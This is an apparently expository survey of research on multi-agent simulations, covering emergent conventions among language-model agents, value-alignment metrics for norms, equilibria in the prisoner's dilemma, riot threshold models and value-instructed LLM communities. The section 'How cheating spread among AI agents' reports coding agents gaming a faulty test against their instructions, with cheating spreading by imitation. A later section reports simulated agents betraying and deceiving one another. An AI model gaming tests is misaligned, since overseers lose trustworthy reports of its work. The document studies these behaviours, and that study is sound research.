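All these simulated agents follow explicit rules for learning from rewards. Groups of language-model agents settle on conventions without such rules. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four language models, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. The fourth and oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

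Any letter would have worked equally well, but agents settled on some much more often than others. This happened even with models whose agents showed no preference at the start. The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Agents running the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so the second choice was balanced too.

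The bias appeared at the third meeting, mainly among agents that had twice failed to match their partners. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, M's share rose to 56%. More agents playing M meant more matches on M, which led more agents to repeat it. Testing the agents before their first meeting could not have revealed this bias, because it depends on how they respond to particular histories.

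In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with socially charged pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical leanings.

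Chance mattered less in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended on "African" in the smallest groups shown, and 100% did in the largest. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using models that included GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken.

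Once a group had settled on a letter, it usually kept it. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. To convert everyone else, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. In one case, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without such agents. Norms can therefore be very stable or very fragile, which is another reason not to treat them simply as the changeable part of behaviour.

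These results show that a group's habits can differ from its members' initial leanings, but not that agents would abandon a rule they had been instructed to follow. A preference for one name over another in a naming game is not a value, and an agent gives up nothing important by switching.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

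Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. By the modellers' 90% standard, cheating had become the norm among agents exposed to it, although every agent's instructions prohibited it.

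A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to a single line in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that line, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such line.

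Agents might copy a teammate's accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission or because the cheat shows them how to pass the test. The evidence supports both explanations. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. But many agents also copied unapproved cheats. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well.

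Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

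Cordova and colleagues describe a stage called internalisation, at which people follow a norm without outside pressure because it has become part of their own values. Vaid's agents showed something similar. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, and the habit seems to have depended mostly on what was in the conversation.

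Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

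The planted agent can't have caused all of this cheating. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the other agents, but 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round. Some may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in clustered networks. This fits the idea that links between distant groups help behaviour spread, but there were too few networks to be sure. The spread also depended on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on another problem.

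Models differed greatly in how they responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, because another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's behaviour without a bad example also did not reliably predict its behaviour with one. When the record contained no accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 58%.

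## Why well-meant values can still settle on a bad outcome

Vaid's agents cheated by ignoring their instructions. But a group can also reach a bad outcome when every agent acts faithfully on its values. For example, two agents who care about equality can settle into a pattern of behaviour that keeps them equally poor. To work out when this happens, we need a way to score how well a pattern of behaviour serves a value.

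### Scoring a norm against a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states and actions as moves between them. A value is then a preference between states. For a given agent and value, a function compares the states before and after a move and returns a number from −1 to 1. The number is positive if the agent prefers the new state with respect to that value, negative if it prefers the old one, and 0 if it is indifferent.

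Norms change which moves are possible or where they lead. Under a 20% income tax, for instance, a payday makes a worker richer by 80% of her salary instead of all of it. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over the state changes that can occur under the norm:

```
                 sum of Prf(before, after) over every step of every path
alignment  =  ------------------------------------------------------------
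                          total number of steps in all paths
```

Prf is the preference function, and a path is a sequence of moves that the norm allows. A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers.

Even small systems have too many paths to list. If each round of a game can end in four ways, ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ paths, more than a million. Sierra and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a random sample of x paths, each with l steps, adding up the preferences and dividing by x × l. Sampling can also make the measure more realistic. The full formula weights all paths equally, but if a modeller generates the sample by letting agents behave as they normally would, likely paths appear more often.

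Sierra and colleagues tried the measure on a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each round they receive:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6 each | Agent 0, partner 9 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 9, partner 0 | 3 each |

Whatever the partner does, the agent gets 3 more by defecting. Yet two defectors receive only half as much as two cooperators.

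The researchers compared three norms for this game: no tax, a flat tax of one-third, and a progressive tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. One player acted at random while the other always made the same choice. For an agent that wants only smaller relative gaps in wealth, the progressive tax was best aligned with equality. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both players' wealth by the same proportion. Agents with either of two milder versions of the value, which also count the agent's own gain, favoured the progressive tax only when their partner always defected.

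The progressive tax cuts the payoff from mutual cooperation to 3 each, the same as for mutual defection, so the players no longer have anything to gain by cooperating. The tax's equality score does not reflect this loss, so an agent that judged norms by equality alone would still choose it. Designers can use the same measure to search for well-aligned norms automatically, so it is important to know what a score omits.

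A score of zero can also mislead. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 on safety. Driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. A car that starts out safe can't do better than 0, so the scores are more useful for comparing norms than for judging one by itself. Barez and Torr caution that their version of the measure has not been empirically validated.

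### When no agent can do better alone

A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but a player who switched to cooperation alone would lower their payoff from 3 to 0.

*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) adapts this idea to agents with any values, which may differ from agent to agent. Montes and Sierra replace payoffs with alignment scores, and single choices with strategies for a whole game. An *alignment equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can serve its own value better by changing only its own strategy. A *Pareto optimal alignment* is a set of strategies that leaves no way to raise one agent's alignment with its own value without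 lowering another's. Montes and Sierra have not worked out the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium must exist.

They illustrate both ideas with ten rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, played by agents who start with nothing and value either equality or personal gain. An agent that values equality looks at the wealth, a and b, that the two players have accumulated by the end of each round:

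```
equality preference = 1 − 2 × |a − b| / (a + b)
```

This gives 1 when the players are equally rich and −1 when one of them has everything. An agent that values personal gain looks only at what it has just received. Gains of 0, 3, 6 and 9 score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

Suppose two players, Mia and Tom, play three rounds:

| Round | Mia | Tom | Wealth afterwards (Mia, Tom) | Equality | Mia's gain |
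|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 15, 6 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 15, 15 | 1 | −1 |

The alignment with equality is the average of the fifth column, 0.71. Mia's alignment with personal gain is 0.11.

### Equality at the bottom

In the first version of the game, each agent picks a probability of cooperating and keeps it for all ten rounds. Montes and Sierra simulated 10,000 games for each pair of probabilities they tested.

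Two gain-seekers end up always defecting, as standard game theory predicts. Each then has an alignment of −1/3, although mutual cooperation would give each 1/3.

Two equality-seekers can be perfectly satisfied with mutual defection. If both always defect, they have 3 each after the first round and 30 each after the last. Their wealth is equal throughout, so equality scores 1, the maximum. If both always cooperate, they finish with 60 each, and equality also scores 1. Both patterns are alignment equilibria, and both are Pareto optimal. Mutual defection counts as Pareto optimal even though it leaves each agent half as rich, because Pareto optimality here depends only on the values the agents hold, and neither agent cares about being richer.

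When Mia seeks gain and Tom seeks equality, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mia earns 3 more per round by defecting, whatever Tom's probability of cooperating, so she always defects. If Tom cooperated, she would get 9 and he would get nothing, so he can keep their wealth equal only by defecting too.

| | Both always defect | Both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's alignment with gain | −1/3 | 1/3 |
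| Tom's alignment with equality | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation would be better for Mia and no worse for Tom, but it isn't stable, because Mia could do better still by defecting. Tom's concern for equality has no effect on the outcome.

### Are all equal probabilities stable?

Montes and Sierra's conclusion that *every* pair of equal probabilities of cooperating is an equilibrium for two equality-seekers can't be true in general, as a single round shows. It would mean, for example, that if both cooperate 30% of the time, neither has any reason to change.

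In one round, equality scores 1 if the agents act alike and −1 if they act differently. Alignment is therefore 1 minus twice the chance that they act differently. If one cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, this is

```
1 − 2 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]  =  (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q)
```

The first agent does best by setting p to 0 when q is below 1/2, because the second bracket is then positive, and by setting p to 1 when q is above 1/2. Its choice makes no difference when q is exactly 1/2. The only equilibria are therefore the pairs in which both probabilities are 0, both are 1/2 or both are 1. Two agents that each cooperate 30% of the time have an alignment of 0.16, and either could raise it to 0.4 by never cooperating.

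Montes and Sierra's claim is more plausible for a longer game. Equality depends on accumulated wealth, so a round that favours one player can offset an earlier round that favoured the other. In an endless game, two agents with the same probability of cooperating would end up with almost equal wealth, whatever that probability was. Ten rounds are too few to guarantee this. If the partner cooperates 10% of the time, an agent that does the same scores about 0.67 on equality, while one that always defects scores about 0.74. The claim is therefore best treated as an approximate description of their ten-round simulation.

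Equal rates of cooperation aren't always stable, which makes the problem worse. In a single round, an agent whose partner cooperates less than half the time serves equality best by not cooperating at all, so two equality-seekers who each cooperate only a little have reason to stop.

### How tit-for-tat changes the result

In the second version of the game, one agent can respond to what happened in the previous round. It cooperates with probability 1/2 in the first round and then follows one of three rules. Under *tit-for-tat*, it copies its partner's last move. Under "mostly cooperate", it defects only if both players defected last time. Under "mostly defect", it cooperates only if both cooperated last time. The partner still chooses one probability, p, for the whole game.

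Suppose Tom, the equality-seeker, plays tit-for-tat. From the second round on, he cooperates with probability p, because he copies a partner who does. Mia's expected gain per round is then

```
both cooperate         p × p × 6
only Mia defects       p × (1 − p) × 9
only Mia cooperates    p × (1 − p) × 0
both defect            (1 − p) × (1 − p) × 3
------------------------------------------
total                  3 + 3p
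```

Mia now earns more the more often she cooperates. In the first round she still gets 3 less by cooperating than by defecting, but over the whole game she can expect 57 if she always cooperates and 33 if she always defects, so a gain-seeker cooperates. Neither agent's values have changed, but the outcome has gone from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

The outcome depends on which agent can respond. If Mia chooses among rules and Tom must pick a fixed probability, "mostly defect" always earns her the most. Tom then serves equality best by defecting, which returns them to their original outcome. Montes and Sierra find that the responsive agent's value determines the equilibrium in all four combinations of values.

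When both agents care about equality, cooperation wins only because it makes an accidental wealth gap smaller relative to their total wealth. The random first move leaves one player 9 ahead in half the games. Later rounds of mutual cooperation or mutual defection add the same amount to both players' wealth, so the gap remains. But mutual cooperation makes both players richer faster, so the gap becomes a smaller share of their total wealth. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating therefore scores about 0.74 on equality and always defecting about 0.65.

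Mia's cooperation also depends on her having to keep the same probability in every round. If she could choose each move separately, she would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when Tom could no longer respond. That would earn her 60 instead of 57. If she doesn't know which round is the last, then with these payoffs, always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

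Montes and Sierra also list "mostly cooperate" as an equilibrium strategy for an equality-seeker facing a gain-seeker, which appears to be a mistake. An agent following this rule defects only if both players defected in the previous round, so once it has cooperated, it never defects again. A partner who always defects would get 90 if the agent opened with cooperation and 30 if it didn't. That averages 60, more than the 57 the partner would get by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation because it punishes a partner who defects alone.

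### What agents learn to do

An equilibrium is an outcome where agents could settle, but they may not reach it. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of agents learn by trial and error over 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs, while others learned from a moral reward, such as the equality of the two payoffs in each round.

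Equality agents paired with selfish ones ended in mutual defection in all 100 runs, as the analysis of Mia and Tom predicts. When paired with each other, they did so in half the runs, as one would expect if both patterns satisfy them equally and chance decides between them.

Three other kinds of moral agent always cooperated with one another. Utilitarian agents maximised the two players' combined payoff, deontological agents lost points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and kind agents gained points whenever they cooperated. All three produced more equality than the equality agents did, but selfish agents exploited them in every run. Agents that weighted kindness and equality equally behaved just like purely kind ones, so they were exploited too. Mixed agents avoided exploitation only when the weight on equality was above 0.8, and they then behaved like pure equality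 agents.

Some of these results depend on how long the agents train. Equality agents exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs, but after 50,000 rounds they had learned to cooperate fully. The even split between two equality agents may also change with longer training.

A longer version of the paper, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), casts doubt on how easily tit-for-tat can restore cooperation. Selfish agents always learned to defect against a tit-for-tat partner, although lasting cooperation would have earned them more. Equality agents ended in mutual defection with the same kind of partner in half the runs. Montes and Sierra had compared the returns from whole strategies, whereas these agents had to discover the benefits of cooperation one move at a time. An agent that learns this way may never find a better response, even when one exists.

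### Equality between unequal agents

So far the players have been interchangeable, and mutual cooperation has produced equal wealth. When their positions differ, a concern for equality can make defection rewarding, not just acceptable.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom faces five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate by staying silent, the prisoner with the record serves six years and the other serves one. If the prisoner with the record betrays the other, the betrayer serves five years and the other serves three. The betrayal reduces the gap from five years to two, so an agent that cared only about equal sentences would prefer it.

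The researchers found similar behaviour in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 time steps. Five of the ten agents earned 0.5 points per apple, and the other five earned 1.5. One method of encouraging equality penalised agents whose rewards differed from the group's average. Under this method, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards. Another method penalised agents for earning less than others, and the low earners stopped moving.

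Demir and colleagues propose judging each agent by where its reward falls between the lowest and highest it has received. In the prisoners' example, mutual silence then puts both at 0.67 of their range, while a betrayal puts one at 0 and the other at 1. In the orchard, agents trained with the corrected methods no longer targeted the high earners. But those methods also had agents rely on local information about one another's rewards, and let designers give more influential agents a stronger social motive, so the adjusted scale probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

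It also doesn't remove the original problem, because mutual betrayal puts both prisoners at 0.33 and is as equal as mutual silence. In the orchard, agents cared about both their own rewards and equality, so they had a reason to prefer the equal outcome with higher rewards. Mia and Tom don't share that reason, because each cares about either rewards or equality, but not both.

### Asking what everyone should do

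Agents can also avoid mutual defection without caring about each other's welfare. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) introduces agents that each seek their own reward, but choose the action that would reward them most if every agent took it, rather than the best response to what the others do. They learn only from rounds in which all the agents happened to act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, a Kant-Q agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never learns what it could gain by exploiting a cooperator.

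In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learning agents always defected and Kant-Q agents always cooperated. The agents were also tested in a simulated fishery where the stock doubles each month up to a limit. Ordinary agents emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. Kant-Q agents kept the lake stocked for all twelve months and caught 120 tons each, whether there were 5 of them or 200. Agents trained on the group's average reward did nearly as well in the best case with 5 agents, averaging 113 tons, but shared the catch unequally.

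These results depend on strong assumptions. All the agents need the same options and interests. In the fishery, they also had to agree beforehand on a shared source of random numbers, so that they would try the same catch at the same time. Without that shared source, they rarely acted alike and so learned little, and a group of five exhausted the lake after about five months. Kant-Q agents also can't detect or punish a partner that always defects. The method suits a group of identical agents better than a mixed one, where the other members may reason differently.

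Language-model agents can learn a similar pattern. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on choices that reflect this kind of Kantian reasoning. The model cooperated at high rates when the group did best if everyone cooperated, though its stated beliefs sometimes didn't match its actions.

### Judging values only by their consequences

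Kantian reasoning also suggests an objection to the alignment measure itself. Many people think that betraying a partner is wrong even if nobody ends up worse off. Sierra and colleagues openly assume instead that the worth of a value depends on the outcomes of the actions it motivates, so their measure gives the same score to two histories that pass through the same states, even if one involved a broken promise.

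Modellers can answer part of this objection by recording more about what happened. If the description of a state includes the players' last moves, an agent can prefer states in which nobody has betrayed a cooperator. More directly, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score each action together with the state in which an agent performs it, so the act itself can count for or against a value. Neither is necessary in Montes and Sierra's game, where a change in wealth of 9 for Mia and 0 for Tom can only mean that she defected while he cooperated. A preference function could penalise that change as a betrayal.

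Averaging is harder to defend. Suppose a betrayal scores −1 and every honest round scores 1. An agent that betrays its partner once in ten rounds still has an alignment of 0.8, because the nine honest rounds offset the betrayal. Someone who regards loyalty as a duty would reject that calculation. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge a related requirement of their approach, that values must eventually be commensurable, meaning that agents can weigh them on a common scale. A threshold rule that discards any strategy with a betrayal would represent a strict duty better than an average does.

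Tom defects in Montes and Sierra's game because equality, as he defines it, does not depend on how much wealth there is to share. Each decision to cooperate adds 3 to the pair's combined wealth, whatever the partner does, so an agent that valued the total would always cooperate. Judging only by consequences does not explain why equality-seekers defect, since Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agents also judged that way and cooperated as reliably as the deontological ones.

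## How the mix of values in a population changes what it does

In Mia and Tom's game, the outcome depended on the combination of the two players' values. In a larger group, it also depends on *prevalence*, the share of the population that holds a given value. A group may become a little more cooperative with each cooperative member it gains. Or it may hardly change until prevalence reaches a *tipping point*, a level at which a small change in prevalence produces a large change in the outcome.

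### Two nearly identical crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains such jumps with a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The threshold depends partly on the person's values and partly on their circumstances, because an arrest would harm some people more than others. Two people with the same threshold may therefore have quite different values.

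Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The replacement raises the average threshold by only 0.01 but reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

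The same rule works for any set of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

```
r(t + 1) = F(r(t))
```

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r).

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 12, about two people start the riot, each round adds fewer people than the last, and the riot stops at four. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly three people start it, every round adds at least one more, and within a dozen rounds everybody has joined. A wider spread gives more people very low or very high thresholds, but only those with low thresholds matter at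 the beginning.

Chance and friendship also affect how many people riot. If a city's thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, and two cities with identical populations can have very different histories. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd with the complete sequence of thresholds usually stopped at one rioter, and the crowd with the gap rarely got beyond ten.

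All this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the collective outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so easier to predict. In the crowd with the gap, for example, if one person joined on impulse, there would be two rioters. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, and the riot would spread to everyone even if the impulsive person went home.

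### A community of language-model agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for similar jumps among language-model agents. They built a simulated community called CIVA, in which 25 residents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, work in three factories. Each factory has a capacity, the most it can produce in a day, and the workers share its output equally:

```
efficiency = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))
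output     = capacity × efficiency
pay        = output / workers
```

A resident starts with about eight units of resources, consumes about one a day, and dies if it doesn't have enough left. Every day it chooses where to work and may send messages. It can also explore, use resources to bring a new resident into the community, give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another resident. An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is richer than the target. If it succeeds, the attacker takes everything the target has, and the target dies.

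A short paragraph in the agents' instructions told them to hold or reject one of Schwartz's ten values. Agents in the control communities had no such paragraph. The main measure of survival is the average population over the run divided by the starting population. A community that started with 25 residents, stayed at 25 for half the run and spent the other half at 5 would score 0.6.

When all the agents had the same instruction, some values mattered much more than others. Conformity made almost no difference. Communities that rejected security or benevolence quickly collapsed, while those that emphasized power or stimulation stayed small. Communities that rejected tradition boomed briefly and then stabilized.

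Zhang and colleagues also measured how easily a community could recover from losses. They started communities with between 3 and 33 residents, told half the agents to reject one value, and estimated whether the population tended to grow or shrink at each size. They found two balance points, where it tended to do neither. Communities tend to return to the upper point after small changes, but they tend to die out below the lower one. The distance between the two is roughly the number of residents a community at the upper point can lose and still recover.

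| Instruction to half the agents | Distance between the balance points |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |

Communities were most fragile when half their members rejected benevolence, and slightly less fragile than normal when half rejected tradition. Emphasising power kept populations low, but rejecting it also made communities more fragile. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility from rejecting power to agents that opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand.

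### Betrayal, flattery and joint attacks

The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to count seven kinds of behaviour in the agents' records. Betrayal and deception both rose with the instruction to value power (correlation 0.87 for each) and fell with the instruction to reject it (−0.87 for betrayal and −0.97 for deception). One agent that valued power invited a second agent to help attack a third, then attacked the second instead. In a community that rejected benevolence, an agent gave an ally a gift and later attacked that ally with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

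Other results seem to contradict the usual meaning of the values. Power went with more cooperation (0.67), and benevolence went with more sycophancy (0.79), meaning flattery or submission intended to win the favour of a stronger agent. The definitions may explain part of this. GPT-5's instructions listed proposing a joint attack as an example of cooperation, so two agents that teamed up to rob a third would count as cooperating. In one example of sycophancy, an agent told another "Your strength inspires me" and proposed a supportive alliance, which could be either flattery or the warmth that the agent's instructions asked for.

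Tradition was associated with more cooperation (0.93) and a more equal distribution of resources, but it held back population growth. It would therefore rank above the rejection of tradition if these communities were judged by equality, but below it if they were judged by population.

### What the factories can support

The factories' total capacity is 25 units a day, and efficiency never quite reaches 1, so 25 residents who each need about one unit can't all support themselves indefinitely. Merging doesn't raise the total, because the winning factory only takes over all of the loser's capacity.

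Merging makes it much easier to get close to the limit. If all 25 residents worked in a single merged factory, they would produce 24.9 units a day, and their savings could cover the shortfall for the whole simulation. If they were spread evenly over three equal factories, they would produce only 16.7 units a day and use up their savings in about 24 days, well short of the 50 or 100 days that runs were set to last. CIVA's factories differ in size, so this is only an illustration. Exploring and merging also use up resources, which lowers the number of residents the community can support.

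Zhang and colleagues write that the formula forces residents to gather in sufficient numbers while avoiding overcrowding. Larger workforces do produce more in total, but with these settings every extra worker lowers everyone's pay. In a factory with a capacity of 10, the figures are:

| Workers | Total output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
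| 10 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

A resident who cares only about pay therefore has no reason to welcome colleagues. The formula also affects another of the study's findings, that benevolence lowered average output per resident from 1.3 to 1.2. When more residents survive and share a fixed capacity, output per resident tends to fall even if nobody works less effectively.

The control communities faced the same shortage, so differences between them and the others can still reflect the instructions. But a shrinking population isn't in itself a sign of bad values, and the rules of this economy probably help determine which values look good. An agent that rejected tradition wrote that merging factories promised efficiency and progress, while one that valued tradition preferred to look after existing ties. If the original factories had been able to feed everyone, looking after existing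 ties might not have hurt the community.

### How precise the tipping points are

To test how the prevalence of a value affects a community, Zhang and colleagues instructed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of agents to hold or reject it. These communities started with 15 residents rather than 25, so food was less scarce. Survival generally improved as more agents valued benevolence or rejected tradition. The researchers report abrupt changes when about 25% of agents rejected benevolence and when about 75% valued power. For most values, they also report disproportionately large shifts at 50% prevalence.

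The appendix gives somewhat different figures, with the sharp changes for benevolence and tradition at about 50% and survival under power already close to zero at that level. The experiment tested only five levels, so it could locate these changes only roughly, and an abrupt change near 25% could lie anywhere between 0% and 50%. Each level also had only three runs, so a single community that collapsed by bad luck could noticeably lower the average.

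Survival was nearly twice as high when all the agents valued benevolence as when 75% did, but this difference may be due to chance. GPT-4o already scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence on a questionnaire without any instruction, and telling it to value benevolence raised the score only to 5.9. Telling it to reject benevolence cut the score to 1.2. Because this was a much bigger change, communities that rejected benevolence are a poor guide to what would happen if agents cared a little less about one another.

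The instructions also changed more than one value at a time. Agents that rejected power were told to value equality and fairness, which Schwartz places under universalism. Those that rejected tradition were told to prefer innovation, which is closer to self-direction and stimulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can't change one value in isolation and that their effects are temporary and uncertain. They also note that a shortage of resources makes benevolence especially important. GPT-5 may share the biases of the agents it assessed, which they acknowledge too, although a manual check of 30 samples found no errors.

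All the agents were told to stay in character, and the sample messages in their instructions included an invitation to attack someone, so the researchers overstate their case when they describe the agents' behaviour as emerging without any further instructions. These prompts were the same in every community, so they can't explain the differences between values, but they may explain why attacks came up at all.

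GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. A model from Mistral showed similar overall patterns, and communities of 100 agents also did better with benevolence than without it. The direction of that effect is therefore better supported than any particular percentage. The researchers warn against treating their thresholds as universal constants.

Other research gives no reason to expect a universal threshold either. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which a committed minority of people tried to overturn a convention. The tipping point was about 25% in a model fitted to the experiment, while estimates from other studies ranged from 3.5% to 40%. Flint Ashery and colleagues found an even wider range among language-model agents playing the naming game. The 25% in the human experiment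 is the share of people who refuse to give up a convention, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 25% in CIVA, which is the share of agents told to reject benevolence.

Where a tipping point falls also depends on who meets whom. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites earlier work in which the minority needed to overturn a convention changed with the structure of group meetings. It also warns that simulations with language models are still unreliable, and recommends simpler models in which researchers can inspect or switch off each mechanism.

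### When agents learn in mixed company

Before language-model agents became common, researchers studied mixed populations using agents that learn by trial and error. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents with different social value orientations. This orientation is the angle that describes how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards, and here it set a target for how rewards should be shared. At 45°, the target was for the others to receive as much on average as the agent itself, and at 90° it was for them to receive everything.

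The agents played in groups of five. In one game, a patch of apple trees stopped producing for good once agents had picked its last apple. In the other, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted river. The table shows total rewards, with equality scores in brackets. A score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | Apple patches | River cleaning |
|---|---|---|
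| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

In the populations where every agent was at 90°, each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but somebody had to take them. Most agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards. McKee and colleagues argue that a mixture of orientations avoids this problem. They found that in both games the typical agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones.

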